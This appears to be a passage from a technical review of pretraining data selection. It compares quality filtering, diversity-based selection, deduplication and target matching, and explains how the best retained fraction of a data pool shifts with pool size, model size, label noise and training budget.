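Another way to stop a quality filter from favouring a few subjects is to apply it separately within each subject. In *QuaDMix*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted documents from RefinedWeb, a 570-billion-token web collection, into 26 domains. They noted that the top 5% by one educational-quality score contained a much larger share of health, jobs and education pages than the original data.

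QuaDMix combines three quality scores with different weights in each domain and ranks the domain's documents. Let r be a document's position in this ranking, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The expected number of times the document appears in the training set is

S(r) = ( 2 / (1 + e^(−λ(ω − r))) )^η + ε if r ≤ ω, and S(r) = ε otherwise.

With ω = 0.05, λ = 100, η = 1 and ε = 0.001, the best document appears about twice. A document at r = 0.04 appears about 1.5 times on average, and one outside the top 5% appears once in a thousand draws. The three weights and four settings for each domain total 182 numbers.

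Liu and colleagues chose these numbers by training 3,000 tiny models with one million parameters each, every one on data from a different random setting. They fitted a regression to predict the loss from the settings and used it to search for the best combination. Training the tiny models took about 3,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 2,300 needed for the final model of 530 million parameters.

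| Data for the 530-million-parameter model | Tokens selected | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 500 billion | 32.3 |
| Optimised domain proportions, no quality score | 500 billion | 33.6 |
| Top documents by educational quality | 30 billion | 37.4 |
| QuaDMix, educational quality only | 30 billion | 37.4 |
| QuaDMix, three quality scores | 30 billion | **39.0** |
| QuaDMix, three scores, looser cutoff | 90 billion | 36.8 |
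| QuaDMix, three scores, loosest cutoff | 180 billion | 35.1 |

Every model trained on 500 billion tokens, so the one with 30 billion selected tokens trained on them about 17 times. The full method beat the best single filter by 1.6 points. The version with only the educational score did no better than an ordinary ranking by that score, so most of this gain came from combining quality scores. Balancing domains alone improved on random selection by 1.3 points.

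A second version of QuaDMix scored 39.5, but its settings were chosen to minimise loss on training questions from five of the nine tasks. The settings for the version that scored 39.0 were chosen using a set of chatbot instructions instead. Both versions were therefore tuned towards a target, although QuaDMix has no explicit step for matching one.

Loosening the cutoffs made these models worse, which seems to contradict the ODiS result. The difference probably comes from the pools. Nemotron-CC's developers had already filtered it heavily, so documents below the top were still good, whereas widening the selection from RefinedWeb let in much more poor text.

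### Optimising variety document by document

Domains and clusters can't separate two similar documents in the same group. *Spokes*, the 2026 method that measures variety by each document's effect on a model's parameters, gives every document its own weight. Let Q be the weighted average quality of the documents and V their weighted Vendi score. Lee and colleagues maximise

α ln Q + (1 − α) ln V.

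At each step, the method increases the weights of documents that would raise this total, decreases the others, and rescales the weights to sum to one. After enough steps, usually fewer than 20, it keeps the documents with the largest weights. To save compute, Lee's team took gradients from only the last two layers of a small model and compressed them to 1,024 numbers per document.

They chose α without benchmark scores, by looking for a selection that overlapped substantially with both the quality-only and variety-only selections. The pools were a heavily filtered part of DCLM and the more lightly filtered FineWeb. Each method kept half of its pool, and each model had about one billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

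| Selection method | DCLM: average of ten benchmarks | FineWeb: average of ten benchmarks | FineWeb: average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| SemDeDup | 52.5 | 44.0 | 41.9 |
| Variety only | 52.9 | 45.6 | 44.3 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Variety and quality | **54.0** | **46.5** | **44.6** |

Combining the two aims beat random selection by about 1.5 points on each pool, while selecting for variety alone beat it by about half a point. On DCLM, the combined selection had a lower average quality score than the quality-only selection (2.95 against 3.18) but produced a better model.

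The FineWeb comparison depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy was 64.1 with random data and 49.5 with the quality filter. Without BoolQ, the quality filter beat random selection by 1.1 points, and the combined method's advantage over the quality filter alone shrank from 1.9 points to 0.6.

Leverage-score sampling, which Ma and colleagues proposed in September 2026, also works document by document but uses embeddings and no quality score. It finds the directions in which the selected embeddings vary and favours documents that lie along the neglected ones. Let z̃ᵢ be a candidate's component along direction i and σᵢ² the share of the selected set's squared length in that direction. Then

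leverage(z) = Σᵢ z̃ᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ),

where λ is a very small constant. Suppose there are two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. A document lying entirely along the common direction scores about 1.1, and one along the rare direction scores about 10. Ma and colleagues prove that the score equals the relative increase in a determinant, the squared volume described in the previous section, when the candidate joins the set.

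The algorithm processes documents in batches of 1,024. It starts with a few random documents, adds those with the highest scores, updates the shares and repeats. Each step uses one matrix calculation for all the candidates, so selection from a web crawl took about three hours, compared with 217 hours for an earlier method with a similar aim.

### Whether quality filters reduce variety

Ma's team trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of web text. They compared their method with random selection and the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline. Code was a useful test because the classifier had learned mostly from question-and-answer text. They measured performance on code in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte, so lower is better.

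| Web text, 40% kept | Seven English benchmarks | Code: bits per byte | Vendi score | Code documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 47.7 | 2.73 | 168 | 1,003 |
| DCLM quality classifier | **50.2** | 2.67 | 179 | 1,544 |
| Leverage-score sampling | 48.9 | **2.56** | **204** | **1,879** |

On the English benchmarks, leverage-score sampling beat random selection by 1.2 points but trailed the quality classifier by 1.3. It beat both on code. A small advantage remained when Ma's team replaced 30% of the training data with dedicated code (0.625 bits per byte against 0.637 for the classifier).

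They interpret this as a loss of diversity from quality filtering, but their figures don't support that for the DCLM classifier. Its selection was narrower than the leverage method's but more varied than a random sample by all seven measures they computed, and it kept about 50% more code documents than the random sample. Two other quality filters kept less code than random selection, with 837 and 712 documents. DSIR, which targeted Wikipedia and books, made a selection slightly less varied than a random sample on the Vendi score and scored 44.8 on the benchmarks, below random selection.

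Quality filters don't always reduce variety. A random sample of a raw web pool contains many similar pages of advertising and spam, and removing them can leave a more varied set. The risk of losing variety depends on what the examples used to build the filter leave out and how strict the cutoff is.

The best overall mixture combined web text from the quality classifier with code selected by leverage score. It gave 51.5 on the English benchmarks and 0.637 bits per byte on code, compared with 50.5 and 0.663 for the same web text with randomly selected code. Using different methods for the two sources is reasonable because there are good quality classifiers for English prose, but it is harder to say what makes a code file good training data.

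### Pools that are already filtered

Whether variety still helps after filtering depends on what the filter removed. LAION-440M had been filtered for caption quality but still contained duplicates, so SemDeDup could remove half of its images with little loss in performance. SemDeDup helped less on C4, whose repeated passages had already been removed.

In tests by Lee's team, SemDeDup gave no gain on DCLM and lost 1.1 points on FineWeb. This doesn't show that deduplication fails in general, because the team set the threshold to remove half of each pool. On FineWeb, that meant treating documents with a similarity of 0.75 as duplicates, which probably removed many useful pages that only shared a subject. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, a 2024 follow-up on image data, instead kept different shares of each pool, 63% of LAION and 80% of DataComp.

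Methods that combine variety with quality gave more consistent gains. The combined version of Spokes gained as much on heavily filtered DCLM as on FineWeb, and ODiS gained on Nemotron-CC. This may be because a filtered pool contains less junk, so a method that favors unusual documents selects fewer bad ones.

These gains are small compared with the effect of the earlier filtering. In Lee's tests, a random sample of DCLM scored 7.4 points higher than a random sample of FineWeb, about five times the gain from the best selection method. The comparison is rough because the two pools differ in more than their quality filters, but it suggests that a developer with a poor pool should clean it first.

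### Images from other regions and languages

An average over familiar benchmarks can hide a loss of coverage. When Abbas and colleagues deduplicated LAION-440M and kept 63% of it, ImageNet accuracy changed by only 0.08 points. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 15.3 points on handwritten digits and falling by 6.4 on one set of satellite images and by 0.6 on a test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken. Accuracy on another set of satellite images rose by 3.7 points, so these results do not show that deduplication harmed any one subject.

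Restricting image-text data to English captions has a clearer effect. Many developers do this, partly because it improves accuracy on ImageNet and COCO, two standard collections whose images come mostly from Western countries. *No Filter* (2024) compares models trained on English pairs with models trained on pairs from all languages, with captions either left in the original language or translated into English. Both kinds of global data gave better results on four tests with wider geographical coverage: Dollar Street (household objects from homes at different income levels), GeoDE (everyday objects from several regions), a collection of landmarks, and MaRVL (concepts from different cultures).

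The English filter reduced accuracy most on images from low-income and non-Western households, where accuracy was already lower. However, removing the filter reduced accuracy on ImageNet and COCO.

The fixed budget explains both effects. Suppose a pool has 400 images with English captions and 600 with captions in other languages, and the developer wants 400 images. A random sample would contain about 160 with English captions, while an English filter would select all 400. The model would then train on 2.5 times as many images of the kind that ImageNet tests and none of the others. A developer who judges filters by ImageNet would therefore choose the English filter and not see the loss from dropping the other images. Keeping those images and translating their captions avoids the loss without requiring the model to learn many languages.

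The selection rule works as intended here, and the problem is the target distribution. A rule that rewards variety would help only if its embeddings distinguished, for example, kitchens in different countries. It would also have to run before the language filter, because later steps can't recover the images the filter removed.

### How far the results reach

In the text experiments, selecting for both quality and variety beat selecting for quality alone, and in some it also beat variety alone. Variety alone beat random selection by 0.4 to 1.3 points, but it lost to a good quality classifier in the largest direct comparison, which used unfiltered web text. Combining the two helps more when different quality scores rank documents differently, as in ODiS and QuaDMix, but it is hard to tell whether the gains in those studies come from more variety or from better measurement of quality.

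All of the models were small. Training the largest, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on D4's selection took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The largest current pretraining runs use about 100,000 times as many. Tirumala and colleagues found that D4's savings grew with model size between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models, but the best amount of filtering also changes with the training budget.

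Differences of about a point are also hard to interpret. Tirumala's team repeated their 1.3-billion-parameter runs with three seeds, but the results for Spokes and leverage-score sampling include no estimate of the variation between training runs. Some benchmarks also show little learning in models of this size. WinoGrande has two answer choices per question, so guessing scores 50, and every model in the Spokes and leverage-score studies scored between 50.8 and 54.5.

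ODiS, QuaDMix, Spokes and leverage-score sampling were also all tested on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, which are English multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. Training on educational and explanatory text improves scores on these tests, which favours the usual quality filters. Apart from the code tests, none of the four studies measured performance on the kinds of text that a quality filter is most likely to remove, such as dialects, specialist forums or languages other than English. Variety might help more on those kinds of text, as it did for images.

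## How training budget and target mismatch change the best balance

In the experiments described so far, the best retained fraction ranged from a few per cent of the pool to nearly all of it. Much of that variation comes from differences in the size of the pool, the size of the model and its training run, and the distance between pool and target, which most of the experiments held fixed. Several teams have varied these factors, either in exactly solvable mathematical models or in large sets of training runs.

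### Hard examples and the size of the pool

With randomly chosen training examples, a model's error usually falls slowly, as a power of the number of examples. Cutting the error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether selecting examples could reduce error faster. They studied the perceptron, a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum.

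A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels P random inputs, and a "student" with N weights trains on a selected fraction f of these examples. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary where the teacher's label changes, so examples with small margins are hard. The student's error depends on f and on α = P/N, the number of examples per weight before selection.

When α is large, keeping the hardest examples beats random selection. When α is small, it does worse than either random selection or keeping the easiest examples. Easy examples show the student roughly where the boundary runs, while hard ones fix its exact position, which helps only if the student already has the rough direction. Sorscher's team found the same switch when they pruned CIFAR-10 by error norm and trained an ordinary image network. This switch may be another reason, besides lost coverage, why accuracy collapsed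 under heavy pruning.

With random selection, the student's error is proportional to 1/α. If the developer keeps a fixed share of the hardest examples, the error falls exponentially at first, then returns to the 1/α rate. To keep the advantage, the developer has to keep a smaller share as the pool grows. The error can then fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, because each new example still provides about one nat of information about the boundary.

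All this assumes a perfect difficulty score. In practice, the score comes from an imperfect model, which Sorscher and colleagues represent as a second student whose weights point at an angle to the teacher's. At an angle of 10 degrees, this scoring model misclassifies one example in 18, and when the pool is very large, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, it misclassifies one in nine, and the threshold rises to 46%. Very strict pruning therefore doesn't help even when the score is fairly accurate.

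Ayed and Hayou go further and argue that pruning by score can't beat the power law once the retained fraction falls to about 30% or less. The two results differ partly because the teacher's labels in Sorscher's model are never wrong, so every hard example is informative. In Ayed and Hayou's simulation, many of the hard examples had the unlikely label.

The practical gains on ImageNet were modest. Sorscher's team compared ten scores for choosing which images to discard. Most did poorly, and the best let the team discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Every score also made the classes less balanced, which hurt accuracy, so the team had to use a rule to restore some of the balance.

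### Wrong labels and imperfect selectors

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adds label errors to this kind of model. The paper uses three directions: the true one, the one that labels the training data, and the one the selector uses to judge difficulty. Label quality is the cosine ρ of the angle between the labelling direction and the true one. The share of wrong labels is arccos(ρ)/π, so a cosine of 0.95 means about one label in ten is wrong. The selector's quality is defined the same way.

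The test error of a linear classifier can be derived exactly in the limit where the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow together. Suppose data is abundant, the selector is excellent and the retained fraction is fixed. Keeping the hardest examples then gives the lowest error if the labels are excellent, while keeping the easiest does if the labels are poor. This is because two slightly different boundaries disagree mostly about examples close to them, so the wrong labels are mostly on hard examples.

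They then compared keeping the hardest examples with random selection in four cases and looked for the best retained fraction.

| | Little data | Abundant data |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | Keep everything | **Keep a small share, the hardest** |
| Inaccurate labels | Keep everything | Keep everything |

Using less data was better in only one case. The grid doesn't show that using all the data is best whenever labels are poor, because it leaves out rules that keep easy examples or check labels. The published settings also contradict each other when the labels are perfect, because they require the selector to agree exactly with the truth and to point 60 degrees away from the labels, which in that case are the truth. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact curves.

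An ImageNet test by Dohmatob and colleagues fits the pattern. They used one model to both label and select images. Keeping the easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. Data size and label quality changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

Dohmatob's team also applies the theory to published results on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 solutions chosen from a set of 59,000 gave 56.7% accuracy, while fine-tuning on the full set gave 53.3%. But on the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. The team suggests that the base model was already strong on most questions but weak on the hardest ones, so it needed more data for those.

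This is plausible, but the fit with the theory is loose. In the theory, ρ describes the source of the labels, but in these experiments a separate, stronger model wrote many of the solutions. The results for the hardest questions also come from several datasets, and one with 114,000 examples did worse than the one with 10,000.

### Reaching a result sooner or reaching a better one

A model trained on selected data can be ahead at a given budget either because it will reach a better final result or because it will reach the same result sooner. *Advancement or Acceleration?* calls the first advancement and the second acceleration. Its main claim is that advancement requires a gap between the data pool and the target distribution that selection can correct.

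The argument is short. Suppose the data comes from several domains, and let Lₖ(θ) be the average loss of a model with parameters θ on domain k. With unlimited data drawn in the proportions wₖ, training finds the parameters that minimise

Σₖ wₖ Lₖ(θ).

If the domains have shares tₖ in the target, the developer wants the lowest possible value of

Σₖ tₖ Lₖ(θ).

When w equals t, the two sums are the same, so training finds the model with the lowest target loss, and no other mixture can do better. Likewise, if the pool has the target's distribution, no subset of its examples can beat the whole pool in the limit.

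This result holds for a model of any size, but it assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best parameters. Large gains are still possible at finite budgets. In a perceptron version with one easy and one hard domain, giving more data to the hard domain lowered the loss early in training, but the advantage disappeared as the budget grew.

The effect of a mismatch is clearest when the pool and target assign different labels to the same examples. Suppose one teacher labels the pool and another, at an angle φ to the first, defines the target. A student trained on the whole pool learns to match the first teacher, so its error on the target is φ/π. If the selector removes the examples whose labels conflict with the target, the student converges halfway between the two teachers, and its error is φ/(2π). For an angle of 30 degrees, selection reduces the error from 16.7% to 8.3%. No amount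 of extra data from the same pool would close this difference.

### Measuring the gap

Jiaxing Wang's team, who wrote *Advancement or Acceleration?*, propose a measure that needs only one training run on the unselected data. If the pool matches the target, the resulting model should fit the target about as well as it fits its own training data. For a model θ, let

d(θ) = loss on the target − loss on the training data.

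Some text is harder to predict than other text, whatever the training set. To remove this effect, they compute the same difference for a reference model that did not train on the data in question. The gap measure is

Δ = | d(baseline) − d(reference) |.

For example, suppose the baseline model has a loss of 2.6 on the target and 2.3 on its training data, while the reference model has 2.5 and 2.4. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.2. When the target consists of the same domains as the training data, Δ is the sum of the absolute values of each domain's weighted difference, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

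Δ is never exactly zero, even without a gap, so Wang's team trained several baselines with different random seeds and measured Δ against held-out data from the pool's own distribution. They counted a value as a gap if it was more than three standard deviations above the average of these measurements. Halfway through training, all of their constructed gaps were at least 140 standard deviations above that average.

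That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the standard deviation covers only variation between seeds. The no-gap value moved between 0.003 and 0.076 during training, so a developer should compare values from the same stage. Δ can also miss a gap, since two different distributions can have similar losses. Its main advantage is that it takes little compute. In these tests, the first tenth of the baseline run was enough to detect the gaps.

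### Mixing and selecting with and without a gap

The first tests mixed data from seven sources, including Wikipedia, books and code. A uniform mix gave each source an equal share, and five published methods produced other shares. Each final model had 160 million parameters, and the scores are perplexities averaged over five runs.

| Training mix | No gap (Δ = 0.076) | Scarce data (Δ = 0.649) | Held-out target (Δ = 0.468) |
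|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19.71 | 28.60 | 49.19 |
| RegMix | 19.80 | 28.24 | 40.63 |
| DoGE | 20.17 | 27.62 | 40.67 |
| Skill-It | 19.68 | 27.38 | 41.08 |
| Aioli | 19.77 | 27.11 | **40.17** |
| TANDEM | **19.66** | **26.02** | 40.24 |

In the no-gap test, the target was also a uniform mix of the seven sources. The methods scored from 19.66 to 20.17, against 19.71 for the uniform mix, so none was clearly better. RegMix was 3.5 points ahead partway through training, but the lead disappeared.

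In the held-out test, the target was Common Crawl, and the pool contained only the other six sources. All five methods scored between 40.2 and 41.1, against 49.19 for the uniform mix. One of the six sources was C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, so the methods could favour a source close to the target.

In the scarce-data test, the target was again uniform, but the pool had only 300 million tokens. With equal shares, the model trained on the smallest sources many times and overfitted them. Methods that used the small sources less did better, and this gap comes from repetition rather than the choice of target.

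The selection tests continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on a pool of 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Each method kept 60% of the tokens. One target was held-out text from the same pool (Δ = 0.016), and the other was a blend of two sets of mathematics questions and answers (Δ = 0.158). Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics problems.

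| Training data | Web-text target: accuracy | Web-text target: loss | Question target: accuracy | Question target: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 17.21 | **1.70** | 17.21 | 1.14 |
| Random 60% | 16.38 | 1.73 | 16.38 | 1.13 |
| Largest error norm | 14.94 | 1.76 | 14.94 | 1.19 |
| RHO-1 (uses the target) | 14.49 | 1.78 | 27.06 | 0.59 |
| BLADE (uses the target) | **17.54** | 1.73 | **31.31** | **0.45** |

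With the web-text target, the best selection method reached 17.5, and its difference from the whole pool's 17.21 is within noise. With the question target, the same method reached 31.31. Selecting by difficulty ignores the target, so its result was the same for both.

However, the accuracy columns use the same eight benchmarks throughout, and the pool was always a poor match for them, so these columns do not compare a matched task with a mismatched one. The difference was whether the selector had information about what kind of material to look for, so the 14-point gain comes mostly from choosing the right target. The loss columns are a cleaner test of the theory. No method beat the whole pool when pool and target matched, but with the question target BLADE cut the loss by more than half.

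Wang's team also blended the two targets in varying proportions. Across these blends, the gain from BLADE increased with Δ, but not in proportion to it. As Δ rose from 0.016 to 0.158, the gain rose from 0.3 to 14.1 points. It had already reached 10.4 points when questions made up 40% of the target and Δ was 0.069.

Selecting data to match a target can also fail to make a model fit that target better, even when it improves benchmark scores. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on web documents that a classifier rated most similar to a reference set. As they made the filter stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but loss on the reference set usually fell and then rose. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters led to a higher loss than no filter.

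They explain that the classifier ranks documents by density ratio, so a strict filter selects documents that represent only the part of the reference set that least resembles the pool, as with the 100 encyclopaedia articles in the three-topic example. A developer who tunes a filter by its loss on the reference set may therefore choose a much looser filter than one who tunes it by benchmark accuracy.

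### What a gap costs a larger model

In theory, a gap is necessary for a lasting gain, but the theory doesn't predict how large the gain will be. For language models, wrong proportions alone may raise the loss only slightly in the long run, because they matter only until a document's opening words reveal what kind of document it is. Suppose that encyclopaedia articles, news stories and forum posts look the same in the pool and in the target, and only their shares differ. A model that learned the pool's distribution perfectly would have a target loss above the minimum by KL(target || pool), which is 0.585 nats per document, or about 0.0006 nats per token for documents of 1,000 tokens.

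A small model can't fit every kind of text well, so using its capacity on the wrong kinds hurts it more than it hurts a larger model. In the held-out test, the uniform mix and TANDEM differed by 0.20 nats per token for the model with 160 million parameters and by 0.14 for the one with 1.1 billion. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and neither model was near its limit, so these tests can't show that the gains would last.

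The calculation doesn't apply when the same input has different answers in the pool and the target, as with the two teachers. It also assumes that the pool contains every kind of text in the target, because a larger model can't learn a language or subject that is missing from the pool.

Mohri and colleagues provide stronger evidence that model size matters. They compared unfiltered data with five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, there was no sign that the unfiltered data would ever beat the looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered data eventually overtook the filtered versions, and it did so earlier in larger models.

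They also added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. The smallest model did worse with these documents. The 330-million-parameter model did better with them after about 11 billion training tokens, unless there were eight times as many shuffled tokens as real ones. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, and a larger model is probably better at learning that such text is a separate kind, so poor data does less damage to its predictions about normal text.

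### Repeated data

A strict filter leaves a small dataset that a long training run has to repeat. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) measured how quickly repeated data loses its value by training CLIP models on a pool of 128 million captioned images.

A widely used filter, developed for the LAION dataset, kept about 10% of the pool. After 128 million training samples, a model trained on the filtered data was 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks, than one trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million samples, when the first model had seen each filtered pair some 35 times, the model trained on the unfiltered pool was more accurate.

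To predict such reversals, they started from the usual power law for error after n samples,

error = a × n^b + d.

Here d is the error that remains however much data the model sees, and b is negative. A more negative b means that the data is more useful. They assumed that b shrinks towards zero each time the model repeats the data. When a model sees a sample for the (k+1)-th time, its value is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

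where τ is the half-life, the number of repetitions that halves b.

The best tenth of the pool had an exponent b of −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had −0.10. By the power law, doubling the samples removes about 12% of the reducible error for the best tenth and about 7% for the fourth-best. If the half-life were four repetitions, the best tenth would by then have a b of only −0.09, and fresh data from the fourth-best tenth would be more useful. In the experiments, the best tenth fell behind fresh data from worse parts of the pool at about its fourth repetition.

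Goyal's team treats the half-life as a measure of diversity, because a varied set loses its usefulness more slowly as training repeats it. Their theory predicts that combining p equally large parts of the pool multiplies each part's half-life by p. They fitted the constants on separate tenths of the pool, then predicted the results of combining them without training on any combination. For ImageNet accuracy, the best choice was the top 10% of the pool for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

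The best tenth of the pool had a longer half-life than the worse tenths. On this measure, the weakness of strict filtering was that it selected too few images, not that it selected the least varied ones. The exact crossover points apply only to these models. CLIP learns by comparing pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, and Goyal and colleagues say that the crossover could come much later for a pool ten times larger.

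### Stricter filters for smaller runs

Looser filtering can help a larger model even when no data is repeated. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues used a method called BETR to rank the documents in Nemotron-CC by closeness to benchmark questions, then kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%. They trained models of many sizes at each setting and fitted curves to predict accuracy at other training budgets.

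The best of the four settings was 3% at 10²⁰ operations, 10% at around 10²² and 30% at 10²³. They summarise the trend as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the best retained share in per cent and C is the number of training operations. The formula gives about 4% at 10²⁰ and 22% at 10²³. A run 10,000 times larger should therefore keep ten times as much of the pool.

The exponent is uncertain. On the other web pool, the fit was F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14, which gives about 10% at 10²³. If both formulas are extended, the first reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the largest current training runs use, while the second reaches it at about 10³⁰. The second figure is close to the Mohri team's estimate of when unfiltered data becomes the better choice, but the pools and methods differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

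The runs behind the fitted curves also stopped at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the 30% figure for 10²³ is a prediction. Mizrahi's team notes that another kind of curve might fit better at extreme scales, where the best share approaches 100%. The direction of the shift is still plausible, since Mohri's team found a similar one with a different method, but a developer shouldn't rely on the formula to set a threshold for a large run.

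Much of the shift seems to come from model size. When Mizrahi's team kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and increased only the number of training tokens D, the best share F rose more slowly, following F = 0.26 × D^0.13 percent, which gives about 7% for 140 billion tokens and about 10% for 1.4 trillion.

The benefit of selection also depended on the task. On Nemotron-CC, unfiltered data needed 10.4 times as much compute as BETR's selection to reach the same accuracy on ARC-Easy, but only 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, a test of language understanding. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the useful information sits in a limited number of documents. Models can learn general language ability from almost any text, so selection helps less with it.

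### Pruning more with more data and filtering less with more compute

Sorscher's result supports pruning more strictly when data is plentiful, while BETR and the CLIP experiments support filtering less in larger runs. Both can hold because the amount of available data and the size of the training run are different variables.

| Study | What grows | What stays fixed | Best retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
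| Sorscher and colleagues | Pool | Model size | Falls |
| Goyal and colleagues | Training samples | Pool and model size | Rises from 10% to 30% |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Model size and training tokens | Pool | Rises from 3% to 30% |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Training tokens | Pool and model size | Rises slowly |
| Mohri and colleagues | Model size and training tokens | Pool | Rises to 100% |

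A developer who wants 100 documents keeps 10% of a pool of 1,000 and 1% of a pool of 10,000. Keeping 500 documents from the pool of 1,000 raises the fraction to 50%. The fraction falls when the pool grows and the number of documents kept stays the same, and it rises when the developer keeps more documents from the same pool.

Sorscher's theory also leads to the same conclusion as BETR when model size is taken into account. The theory measures how plentiful data is by the number of examples per weight, and a larger model has fewer examples per weight from the same pool. Mizrahi's team found that the most efficient runs used 10 to 12 training tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 10²⁰ operations then suits a model of about 1.2 billion parameters, and one of 10²³ suits about 39 billion. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, or about 5,100 per parameter for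 the smaller model but only 160 for the larger one. By this standard, data is much scarcer for the larger model, so the developer should keep more of the pool. The theory is based on a perceptron, which is much simpler than a language model, so it explains the direction of the change but not its size.

The two lines of work also remove different kinds of data. The perceptron's pool has no noise or irrelevant text, and pruning removes easy examples that would teach the student little. A web filter mainly removes text that is junk or far from the target. A larger pool makes easy examples more redundant but doesn't make junk more harmful, and junk harms a larger model less.

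A longer run also makes it harder to match a target without repeating documents. In the three-topic pool, the largest set that matches the target exactly has 200 documents. With a budget of 1,000 document readings, a developer can train on those 200 five times, on 500 documents twice with a divergence of at least 0.22, or on the whole pool once with a divergence of 0.585. A small model with a reliable target would probably do best with one of the closer matches. For a large model, or one whose target is only a guess, the additional documents would probably help more than a closer match.
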